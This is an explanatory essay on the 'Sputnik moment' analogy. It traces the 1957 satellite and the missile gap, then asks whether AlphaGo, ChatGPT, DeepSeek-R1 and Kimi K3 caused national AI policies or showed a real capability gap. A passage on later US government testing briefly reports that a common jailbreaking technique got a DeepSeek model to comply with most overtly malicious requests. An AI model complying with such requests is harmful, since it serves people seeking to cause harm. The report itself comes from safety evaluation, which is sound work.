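# The "Sputnik moment" analogy for AI surprises

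## The 1957 satellite and what "Sputnik moment" claims

A "Sputnik moment" is a technological surprise that people take as a sign that a rival has caught up or pulled ahead, and as a call for a national effort. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. In artificial intelligence, commentators now apply the phrase to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016; to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022; and to two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.

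The phrase combines four claims. Some can be true while others are false, and not all of them hold even for 1957. The surprise claim is that people did not expect the event, and its truth may depend on whether "people" means officials, journalists or the public. The gap claim is that the event shows a rival to be ahead or level. The response claim is that the shock caused the policies that followed. The prescription is that the country should race its rival. Because this is advice, polls and missile counts can't settle it, but it depends partly on the gap claim, since a country has much less reason to race a rival that is behind.

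### The satellite and the rocket

Sputnik was a polished metal sphere with four antennas, 22 inches across and 184 pounds in weight. It did little except transmit a radio beep that receivers on the ground could easily pick up. It circled the earth about every ninety minutes and burned up after three months. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a history of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, explains that Americans worried mostly about the Soviet R-7 rocket that launched it, because a rocket that could orbit a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nobody had a defense against such a rocket, called an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), once it was in flight.

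The United States then suffered two more setbacks. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. On 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the Navy's Vanguard rocket exploded on its launchpad in front of the press. The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958.

The government responded quickly. On 7 November 1957 Eisenhower announced that he was appointing James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as science adviser and moving an existing committee of scientists into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) and gave it the military space projects. On 29 July Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA, and on 2 September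 he signed the National Defense Education Act, a program his administration had proposed at $1.6 billion over four years. The defense budget also rose by about $2 billion.

### Who was surprised

US officials had expected a Soviet satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in 1955 that they would launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a program of joint research that began in July 1957. Keeley writes in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the intelligence agencies, the military and the administration all knew a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957. Days before the launch, a Soviet scientist at a conference in Washington said his country was about to launch one, according to Launius in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*. But Eisenhower admitted that Sputnik's weight had astonished his scientists. It weighed 184 pounds,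 while the first satellite in the American Vanguard program was to weigh about 3.5 pounds.

The public's reaction is more disputed. Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, wrote that only the word "hysteria" began to capture the mood, and he compared the effect on public opinion to Pearl Harbor. Polls from the time fit this account poorly. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records a seminar a year later at which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them. Gallup had found that only about half of people were surprised. In an Opinion Research Corporation sample, 13 percent thought the US had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed the US could send up its own satellite within thirty days. Michael concluded that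 if there was any trauma, it occurred in Washington, where officials took their cue from the newspapers and misjudged how much everyone else cared.

Some of this calm probably came from ignorance, since half the public had never heard of an earth satellite six months before the launch. Other polls showed more concern. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* reports that half of Americans soon told Gallup the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets, and that by early 1958 more than a third thought Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours. Both sets of results can be true, since people can believe a rival leads and fear what it might do without panicking.

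*Eisenhower for Our Time* quotes the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who blames the crisis on "elite voices", chiefly politicians and journalists, some of them sincere and others aware that the president was vulnerable. Launius later came closer to this view. In *Sputnik Moments*, a Space.com article, he agreed that the launch caught the public off guard, but wrote that concern fully developed only about two months later, after Laika's flight and the Vanguard failure. This evidence suggests that the surprise was real and was voiced much more loudly in Congress and the press than among the general public.

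### The missile gap

The Soviet Union really was ahead in satellites, by about four months, largely because the US had let it get ahead. An Army Jupiter-C rocket had reached an altitude of 682 miles in September 1956. After Sputnik, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Army's rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The administration had given the job to the Navy's Vanguard, an entirely new rocket, partly to keep satellite work from interfering with missile development.

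The "missile gap" was the separate belief that the Soviets also had a growing lead in ICBMs. Sputnik's weight seemed to prove it, but Soviet engineers had built a huge rocket because they could not yet make their instruments light. Their warheads were still too big for the missile's nose cone, and their guidance was too poor to count on hitting a target. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He told the *New York Times* that only the "technically ignorant" could still doubt the Soviet missile, and that the Americans would have launched a satellite already if they had an ICBM of their own.

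The belief gained authority from a study commissioned before the launch. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the National Security Council authorized it in April 1957 as part of its work on fallout shelters, and more than ninety people took part under H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation. The panel went well beyond shelters in its report, which it delivered on 7 November, four days after Laika's launch. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually known as the Gaither report, warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to strike an American bomber force "almost completely vulnerable under present programs". The panel wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, as part of a package that would cost an extra $3–5 billion a year for five years. The *Washington Post* published a summary in December.

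Eisenhower had reasons for doubt that he could not give in public. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, and the pictures showed an ICBM program in early testing, with no preparations for deployment. He could not publish them without admitting that the United States had violated Soviet airspace. But *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode by Bird and Bird, says that the intelligence agencies gave his administration no clear picture of how many missiles the Soviets were building or deploying, and it calls the high estimates reasonable, although wrong. The planes covered only part of the country, so photographs that showed no launch sites were good evidence but could not rule out sites elsewhere. Some of Eisenhower's confidence must therefore have been judgment.

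The forecasts show that there was much room for disagreement. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, lists what each service had predicted in 1960. By June 1961 the official figure was 50–100 launchers, which a September memorandum in the collection of the State Department's Office of the Historian calls "probably too high". *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a National Intelligence Estimate, then cut the number to 10–25.

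| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM programs, gave the highest numbers each time. By then, photographs from new spy satellites had settled most of the argument. According to the estimate, the Soviets had chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they worked on better ones. Even 10–25 may have been too high, since according to a NASA history, the Soviets only ever deployed four R-7s as ICBMs.

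That October, Roswell Gilpatric, by then the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the US had dozens of ICBMs, 96 missiles aboard six Polaris submarines and about 600 heavy bombers. The missile gap was therefore in America's favor. Europe had more reason to worry, because the same September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250–300, most of them within reach of NATO targets. John F. Kennedy had already won the presidency after campaigning on closing a supposed Soviet lead.

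The surprise of Sputnik led Americans to believe, wrongly and for four years, in a Soviet missile lead. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a 1968 CIA paper, argues that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the impression that Soviet missile and space successes made on everyone, including the estimators, from the summer of 1957, and the public habit of comparing the missiles the Soviets might build with the ones the US had planned. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, but its account fits the order of events. Sputnik showed that the Soviets could build one very powerful rocket. Americans took it as evidence of how many working missiles the Soviets had or soon would have, though the satellite had almost nothing to do with that number.

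### What the shock caused

NASA is the best case for the response claim. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower was still telling Republican leaders that space work should stay in the Defense Department, saying "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" By 2 April he had sent Congress a proposal for a civilian agency. In between, senators pushed rival schemes and his science advisers pressed him to change his mind. That reversal is hard to imagine without Sputnik, although NASA grew out of an aviation research body founded in 1915 that had already begun to move into space research.

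US spending on missiles, by contrast, had already grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, so the extra money after Sputnik went to a buildup that was well under way.

Historians argue most about the education act. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned toward science and mathematics before the launch, because their plan for federal aid to build classrooms had stalled in the fight over desegregation. Supporters of federal aid in Congress had also been trying for years, but the House had blocked them. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee in charge, recalls writing to his chairman, Lister Hill, that Sputnik was their opportunity. McClure also claimed credit for the act's "God-awful title". He thought that education had little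 to do with defending the country, but that nobody could attack a defense bill.

Urban, in *More than science and Sputnik*, the main recent history of the act, emphasizes the politicians' role. In Murphey's summary of the book, two liberal Democrats and two moderate Republicans wanted different things from federal money, and their goals converged in one law. Urban also finds that the act did much more for universities than for schools, and very little for school science. Davis (2011), in *The NDEA and American Education*, accepts all of this but argues that the reaction to Sputnik made the act possible. That seems the most defensible reading, since the ideas behind the act were older than the satellite but won a majority because of the reaction to it.

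### Whether to race

In January 1958, Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, told fellow Democrats that whoever won the "urgent race" for outer space would have total control over the earth. Eisenhower held that the satellite program had never been a race, and that military spending on the scale his critics wanted would damage the economy it was supposed to protect. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had told him that the country could not change its research program every time the Russians did something.

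Eisenhower made concessions anyway on defense spending, schools and NASA, though each was smaller than others wanted. Historians have mostly approved. In *The Sputnik Challenge*, Robert Divine judged that events had vindicated Eisenhower's refusal of "hasty or extreme measures", but faulted him for failing to convince the public that it was safe. The weapons programs show some of the harm done by haste. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programs that received new or faster funding at the same time, and say that the government had no basis for prioritizing them until the 1961 estimate.

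Advocates of a race reply that the laboratories, student loans and space program were worth having whatever the Soviets were doing. Eisenhower partly agreed. He told his science advisers that the alarm might be useful, and he also wanted to speed up missile and satellite work. But this is an argument for spending on science, and it would have been just as strong without Sputnik.

### From event to stock phrase

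Americans kept using "Sputnik" as a figure of speech after fears of a missile gap had faded, applying it to a Japanese supercomputer in 2002 and a Chinese one in 2010. On 25 January 2011 President Barack Obama told Congress in his State of the Union address that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment". He recalled that NASA had not existed when Sputnik flew and that investment in research and education had helped the country overtake the Soviets, and he asked for money for biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. No single foreign achievement had just shocked the country. The phrase had more or less lost its sense of surprise and now expressed a general worry about competitors and a recommendation to spend.

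When applied to AI, the analogy again involves a surprise, and people usually compare frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. The gap becomes a capability gap, which is how far one side's best systems trail the other's, measured in months or in points on a standard test (a benchmark). Some of the models are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Much of the policy argument is about export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and remote access to them, in this case for Chinese companies. The call to race now usually comes with a race narrative, which presents AI development as a contest between states, above all the United States and China, that one side will win.

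## AlphaGo and ChatGPT: did the shock cause the policy?

Some of the policies that followed Sputnik were already being developed before the launch, and the same may be true of the policies that followed AlphaGo and ChatGPT. China and South Korea announced large AI programs soon after AlphaGo's victories, and several governments acted within months of ChatGPT's release, but this timing alone can't show that the shock caused the policy.

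### China and the two Go matches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround the other's. The board allows more positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so no computer can win by checking every line of play. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had relied largely on checking lines of play quickly. AlphaGo used deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. One neural network suggested moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search then looked ahead along only the most promising lines. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, trained the program on human games and then had it play against itself.

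AlphaGo played its first big match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1, losing only the fourth game, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, 3–0. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the defeat.

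On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to lead the world in some technologies, with an industry worth 400 billion yuan, and by 2030 it was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) estimates that meeting the 2020 industry target required roughly tenfold growth in three years.

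The best-known argument that AlphaGo caused China's AI policy is in Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee, an AI researcher turned venture capitalist, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment". Go was one of four arts that scholars in ancient China had to master, and more than 280 million Chinese people watched AlphaGo's 2016 games, which most Americans barely noticed. Students, founders and investors then rushed into AI. The State Council published its AI plan less than two months after AlphaGo's last game against Ke Jie in 2017. That year, Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI, exceeding American investors' share for the first time.

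Two professors who had advised on the plan made a similar claim in 2017. They told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo had been a Sputnik moment, and Ding cites them as saying that it made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. This is better evidence than the viewing figures because the professors had seen some of the process from the inside, but it is still the recollection of two people who had helped to write the policy they were explaining.

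The venture figures are weaker evidence. Kai-Fu Lee writes that by 2017 investors had "already responded" to the government's call, but the call came in late July of that year, and the 48 percent figure covers the whole year. The boom had also started before the call. According to Ding, more AI companies started up in China, and raised more money, in 2014–2016 than in all the years before.

Writers also disagree about which AlphaGo match was the Sputnik moment. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations names Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* and Newsweek (2019) name Ke Jie's in 2017. The choice matters to the claim that China's AI policy was a response to the shock, because much of that policy came between the two matches. The dates below come mostly from Ding, but the month of the three-year AI plan comes from a slide deck by SPRI,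 a South Korean software policy institute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2006 | China issues a 15-year science plan with sixteen "megaprojects" |
| May 2015 | China issues Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese ministries publish a five-year robotics plan |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies publish a three-year AI plan |
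| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to a new list of megaprojects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases its AI plan |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started the policy. AI already had megaproject status by then, which brings substantial funding, and the State Council finished its text on 8 July, six weeks after the match. The 2016 match is a more likely trigger, although ministries published plans one and two months later that they had probably begun drafting before the match.

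Ding also finds that Beijing used American strategy as a reference point. After the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for military technology in 2014, the Chinese military revised its modernization plans to invest more in AI. Analysts noticed similarities between the State Council's plan and the three White House reports. On this reading, AlphaGo was one of several American developments that Chinese officials were following, and perhaps not the most important. Ding still calls the match "one turning point" and notes that it set off the year's biggest spike in Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence". The month after the match, military thinkers held a workshop on what it meant for command decisions. Ding also warns that outsiders may be assuming that Chinese officials react to events as outsiders would.

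Domestic politics also explains a good deal of the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a product of central planning, with some passages included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Triolo and Webster, two of the paper's authors, think the science ministry, which had been losing influence, drove the plan to stay relevant. In its own account of the strategic situation, the State Council cites other countries' AI strategies, slower growth and an aging population. It doesn't mention AlphaGo, but a government might well prefer not to credit an American company's Go program for its national strategy.

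### Telling a cause from an occasion

A shock causes a policy if, without it, the policy would not have existed or would have been clearly smaller or different. It is only an occasion if officials used it to launch something they would have launched anyway. Many cases fall in between, because a shock can bring a policy forward by a year or increase its budget.

Drafts and minutes from before the match would be the most helpful evidence, but few outsiders have seen any from China. Another kind of evidence comes from countries that did not feel the shock. Few Americans paid attention to the 2016 match, yet the White House published its AI research strategy seven months later. Japan also set up a national council on AI strategy in April 2016, according to SPRI. So governments were turning to AI even without a shock over Go, probably because deep learning had started to work, which was also why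 AlphaGo won. The match most likely sped up China's policy and raised its rank, but China would probably have had a national AI plan within a few years anyway.

Budgets are a third kind of evidence. If a shock caused new spending, spending should have risen above its earlier trend. Of the countries discussed here, only South Korea has enough published figures to check this.

### South Korea's trillion won

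On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game, President Park Geun-hye met AI experts and officials. HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* called it a "hastily-arranged meeting". The same day, her government promised to spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on AI by 2020. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) reports that Park said the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country "the importance of AI before it is too late".

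No other response to AlphaGo came so fast, but parts of it predated the match. A state laboratory began a study for the government's science advisers in August 2015. It appeared that December as Oh, Yoon and colleagues' *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (2015), which proposed ways to make the country more competitive in AI. On 15 March 2016, before Park's announcement, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the science ministry was speeding up work on AI and would support a private research institute in the first half of the year. The article expected AlphaGo to be the "trigger" for government investment.

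The trillion won also included money the government was already likely to spend. Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state agency that evaluates science spending, worked out the figures in a paper on investment priorities, *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*. The government was already spending 135.2 billion won on AI research in 2016. If that counts toward the trillion, 864.8 billion was left for the next four years, or about 216 billion a year, which is 60 percent more than in 2016. But Lee projected that existing trends would have brought spending to 744.1 billion won over the five years, so the announcement added only about 260 billion, roughly a quarter of the headline figure.

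That is still a real increase, and it supports a modest version of the response claim. The total may have been higher, since the government also approved a 768 billion won AI project in August 2016, and it is unclear how far the two sums overlap. But Lee Dong-wook reported that some applicants were presenting existing projects as AI to win the money. The 2016 budget was also an odd fit for the lesson of the match, with 47.6 billion won going to brain science and just 2.9 billion to machine learning, the kind of technology behind AlphaGo.

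The research institute was supposed to be the center of the program. Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, Naver, SK Telecom and KT agreed to back it, with about 3 billion won each according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, and it opened in October 2016. Park lost office in a corruption scandal the following March. The institute survived, but apparently on a much smaller scale than its founders had intended. BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, an undated entry in a database of start-ups, lists 14 employees working on financial AI and virtual characters.

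Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, kept the policy and promoted it as part of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase the World Economic Forum had popularized in January 2016, two months before the match. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase". Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor, said that little had changed, but credited the match with making government and business see that AI mattered. In Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future*, Im Il of Yonsei University doubted that politicians who talked about a "fourth industrial revolution" had well-thought-out policies for it.

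The money did grow later. A 2018 plan promised 2.2 trillion won and 5,000 specialists by 2022, and OpenGov Asia reported that the science ministry admitted the country was far behind China and the United States. In 2019 Moon recalled Lee Sedol's defeat in a speech printed in the South Korean government's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019). In February 2025 the National AI Committee cited a newer shock, opening its plan for more computing power, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), with the competition stirred up by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

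Spending then rose to a different scale:

- In April 2025 the government proposed an extra AI budget of about 1.8 trillion won. It set aside 1.46 trillion of this for 10,000 advanced chips, according to the ministries' joint follow-up paper, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025).
- In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national AI models with 200 billion won of support, as The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reported.
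- For 2026 it planned to spend nearly 10 trillion won on AI. BizHankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?* reported fears of waste, because 14 projects had skipped the usual feasibility study.
- On 17 March 2026, ten years to the day after Park's announcement, it said that a state investment fund would put 10 trillion won into AI that year, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*.
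- For 2027 the science ministry has proposed about 9.4 trillion won, half of it for a Korean frontier model, as Financial News (2026) reported.

The ministry's proposal for 2027 alone is more than nine times the sum that Park promised over five years. It is hard to attribute much of that increase to the AlphaGo match. South Korea has since had three more presidents and at least two more AI shocks, and AI has become a far bigger industry.

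South Korea's experience also differs from 1957 because there was no enemy. The winner was a London company with an American owner, and both countries were friendly to South Korea. Koreans did conclude that they were behind, by 2.6 years according to an official estimate quoted by ETNews, but the comparison was with "advanced countries" in general. Park talked about new industries and jobs. In China, the same program's success became part of a story about catching up with the United States. AlphaGo's victory could support either account, so the rivalry in the Chinese version must have come from relations between China and the United States before the match.

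### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Specialists had less reason to be surprised than the public, since OpenAI had described the kind of model behind it in 2020 and Google had similar, unreleased systems. Almost nobody expected so many people to want to use such a system.

Google, another American company, was the first to react. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams onto new AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. This is about the clearest case of a surprise causing a response, because Google already had the technology and had been holding it back, then changed course within weeks of a competitor's success. But the rivalry was commercial, and a Sputnik moment is supposed to involve rivalry between countries.

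Among countries, the analogy fits China best. ChatGPT was an American success in a field where the State Council had aimed for China to draw level with the leaders by 2020, and OpenAI did not offer it in China. In a *New York Times* column in February 2023 titled "Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT", Li Yuan put much of the blame on censorship and the government's crackdown on technology companies. The State Council had identified other weaknesses in 2017, when it wrote that China lacked "major original results" in basic theory and core algorithms and was short of high-end chips, according to DigiChina's translation. If AlphaGo did cause the 2017 plan, the plan did not prevent a second such shock five years later.

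Chinese companies responded quickly. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, Alibaba followed in April, and dozens of other models came out within the year. Baidu had been developing language models under the Ernie name since 2019, so here too the shock sped up existing work.

The Chinese government's most visible response was regulation. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI that would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, in force from August, softened this requirement and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. Regulators had already issued rules on AI-generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out.

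The European Union's AI Act was also underway before ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. After ChatGPT, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and the final act, which took effect in August 2024, kept a version of them. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused the act, but it probably changed what the act covers, though EU governments had already been discussing general-purpose systems in 2022.

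In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce meant both to build national capability and to make AI safe. Safety soon became the priority. In November the government held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed the same declaration on AI risks. It also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The American responses to Sputnik in 1957–58 included nothing similar, since they all aimed to build more or learn more.

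South Korea again spent money, putting 390.1 billion won into very large AI models in April 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Invests 390.1 Billion Won in Super Large AI*. That September it planned to spend 909 billion won on AI in 2024. But in May 2024 it also announced a safety institute, after the United States, Britain and Japan had set up theirs. The institute's stated aims were leadership in the global AI race and fewer harms from the technology, according to the same newspaper's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. By then ChatGPT was eighteen months old, and the example of other governments probably mattered more than the original surprise. Even so, the responses to ChatGPT suggest that a shock does not automatically lead to a race. Governments that had seen the same product chose regulation, safety testing, subsidies or some mixture,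 largely depending on what they had already been working on.

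## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3: had China caught up?

AlphaGo and ChatGPT came from American-owned companies, so they gave the United States no reason to think it was behind. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 are Chinese, and people who called them Sputnik moments usually meant that China had caught up or was about to pull ahead. Both models were only months behind the best American ones overall when they came out. Estimates of how many months vary a lot, mostly because people measure different things.

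### A week in January 2025

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company's free app soon topped the App Store charts. On 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025) went further the next morning, writing in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* that China might be about to eclipse the United States.

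That Monday Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about 17 percent of its value. US technology stocks together lost $1 trillion, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defense think tank RUSI. President Donald Trump said the same day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

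Investors were reacting late. As in 1957, specialists already knew most of what shocked everyone else. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it released in December, when it also published the low training cost that now alarmed investors. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that people should have noticed it a month earlier. He suspected that R1 drew more attention partly because users could read its reasoning, which OpenAI's rival model hid.

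### What R1 could do

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base version, mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checked the answers, and training made successful approaches more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that this training alone raised an early version's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent, against 79.2 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 75.7.

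The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which R1 scores 139.7 and o1 142.7. Their margins of error don't quite overlap, so o1 was probably a little better. OpenAI had released o1 five weeks before R1 came out. It had released o1-mini, a smaller model that R1 beat, in September 2024. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind OpenAI.

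Amodei agreed that R1's results were similar to o1's, but expected this to be temporary. Companies had only just begun to spend money on this kind of reinforcement learning, so any lab with a strong base model could make large gains for about a million dollars. He thought few would keep up once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, but events over the following year supported his prediction. OpenAI released a better model, o3, in April 2025, and no Chinese model beat it on Epoch AI's scale until Kimi K2.5 nine months later.

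### The $5.6 million and the chips

The training cost did as much as the scores to persuade people that China had caught up. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it at $5.576 million. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and the report assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

The $5.58 million figure covers only the final training of V3. It leaves out salaries and the cost of turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. It also leaves out earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek disclosed alongside the figure. Bank of America still called the claim "misleading" because of the omitted research, PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported.

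DeepSeek's number is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and training data that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

It was a mistake to compare the cost of DeepSeek's training run with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than that. But the company as a whole had expensive hardware. Press reports said it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was a half to a third of what a major American lab had.

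Amodei also argued that V3 only kept to the usual trend, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. This may understate DeepSeek's achievement. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months before V3, took 30.8 million GPU hours to train on better chips and performed no better. But Meta's design was inefficient because it used all its parameters for every word, while V3 used about a twentieth of them. DeepSeek's efficiency was real, but an American lab could copy it, especially since DeepSeek had published its methods.

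DeepSeek's chips are weak evidence about whether the export controls worked. The H800 was a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China under the 2022 rules. The US banned its export to China in October 2023, so DeepSeek probably bought its H800s before then. Amodei thought some of DeepSeek's other chips had very likely been smuggled, while Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied with the rules. DeepSeek's founder had said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

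### Would anything have counted?

In a RUSI commentary, Roberts found "few meaningful parallels" between R1 and Sputnik. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with far more computing power, so he saw no sign that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. In his view, a true Sputnik moment required China to have surpassed American capabilities.

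China could still cause a Sputnik moment in two ways. Chinese companies were putting more effort into cheap, practical products, and if these raised productivity across the economy, Americans might slowly realize that they had chosen the wrong path. The other way, closer to the surprise of 1957, was a sudden Chinese success with a different kind of AI. American companies had bet almost entirely on larger models, while Chinese researchers were also exploring alternatives such as brain-inspired systems.

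Roberts's test of the gap claim is fair, but the fears of 1957 would have failed it, since the missile gap did not exist. The closest parallel with 1957 may be the mistake of judging a rival's overall strength from one impressive product.

Later testing supported Roberts. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, and it solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took the report to mean that "American AI dominates". But the American models included GPT-5, released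 in August 2025, so the results don't show how R1 compared with its American rivals in January. They are a fairer test of DeepSeek's V3.1, which came out the same month as GPT-5 and also did worse than the best American model.

### Mythos and Kimi K3

In April 2026 the worry was on the Chinese side. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public and shared it only with selected partners, under the name Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected reactions from Chinese media and technologists, and found grudging respect and few doubts about Anthropic's claims. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC warned that excluding Chinese companies from Glasswing could widen the gap in AI security. A writer for Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, predicted that once the leaders stopped selling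 their best models, other labs would struggle even to find out how those models worked. None of the people ChinaTalk quoted called for a national program, the usual prescription after a "Sputnik moment."

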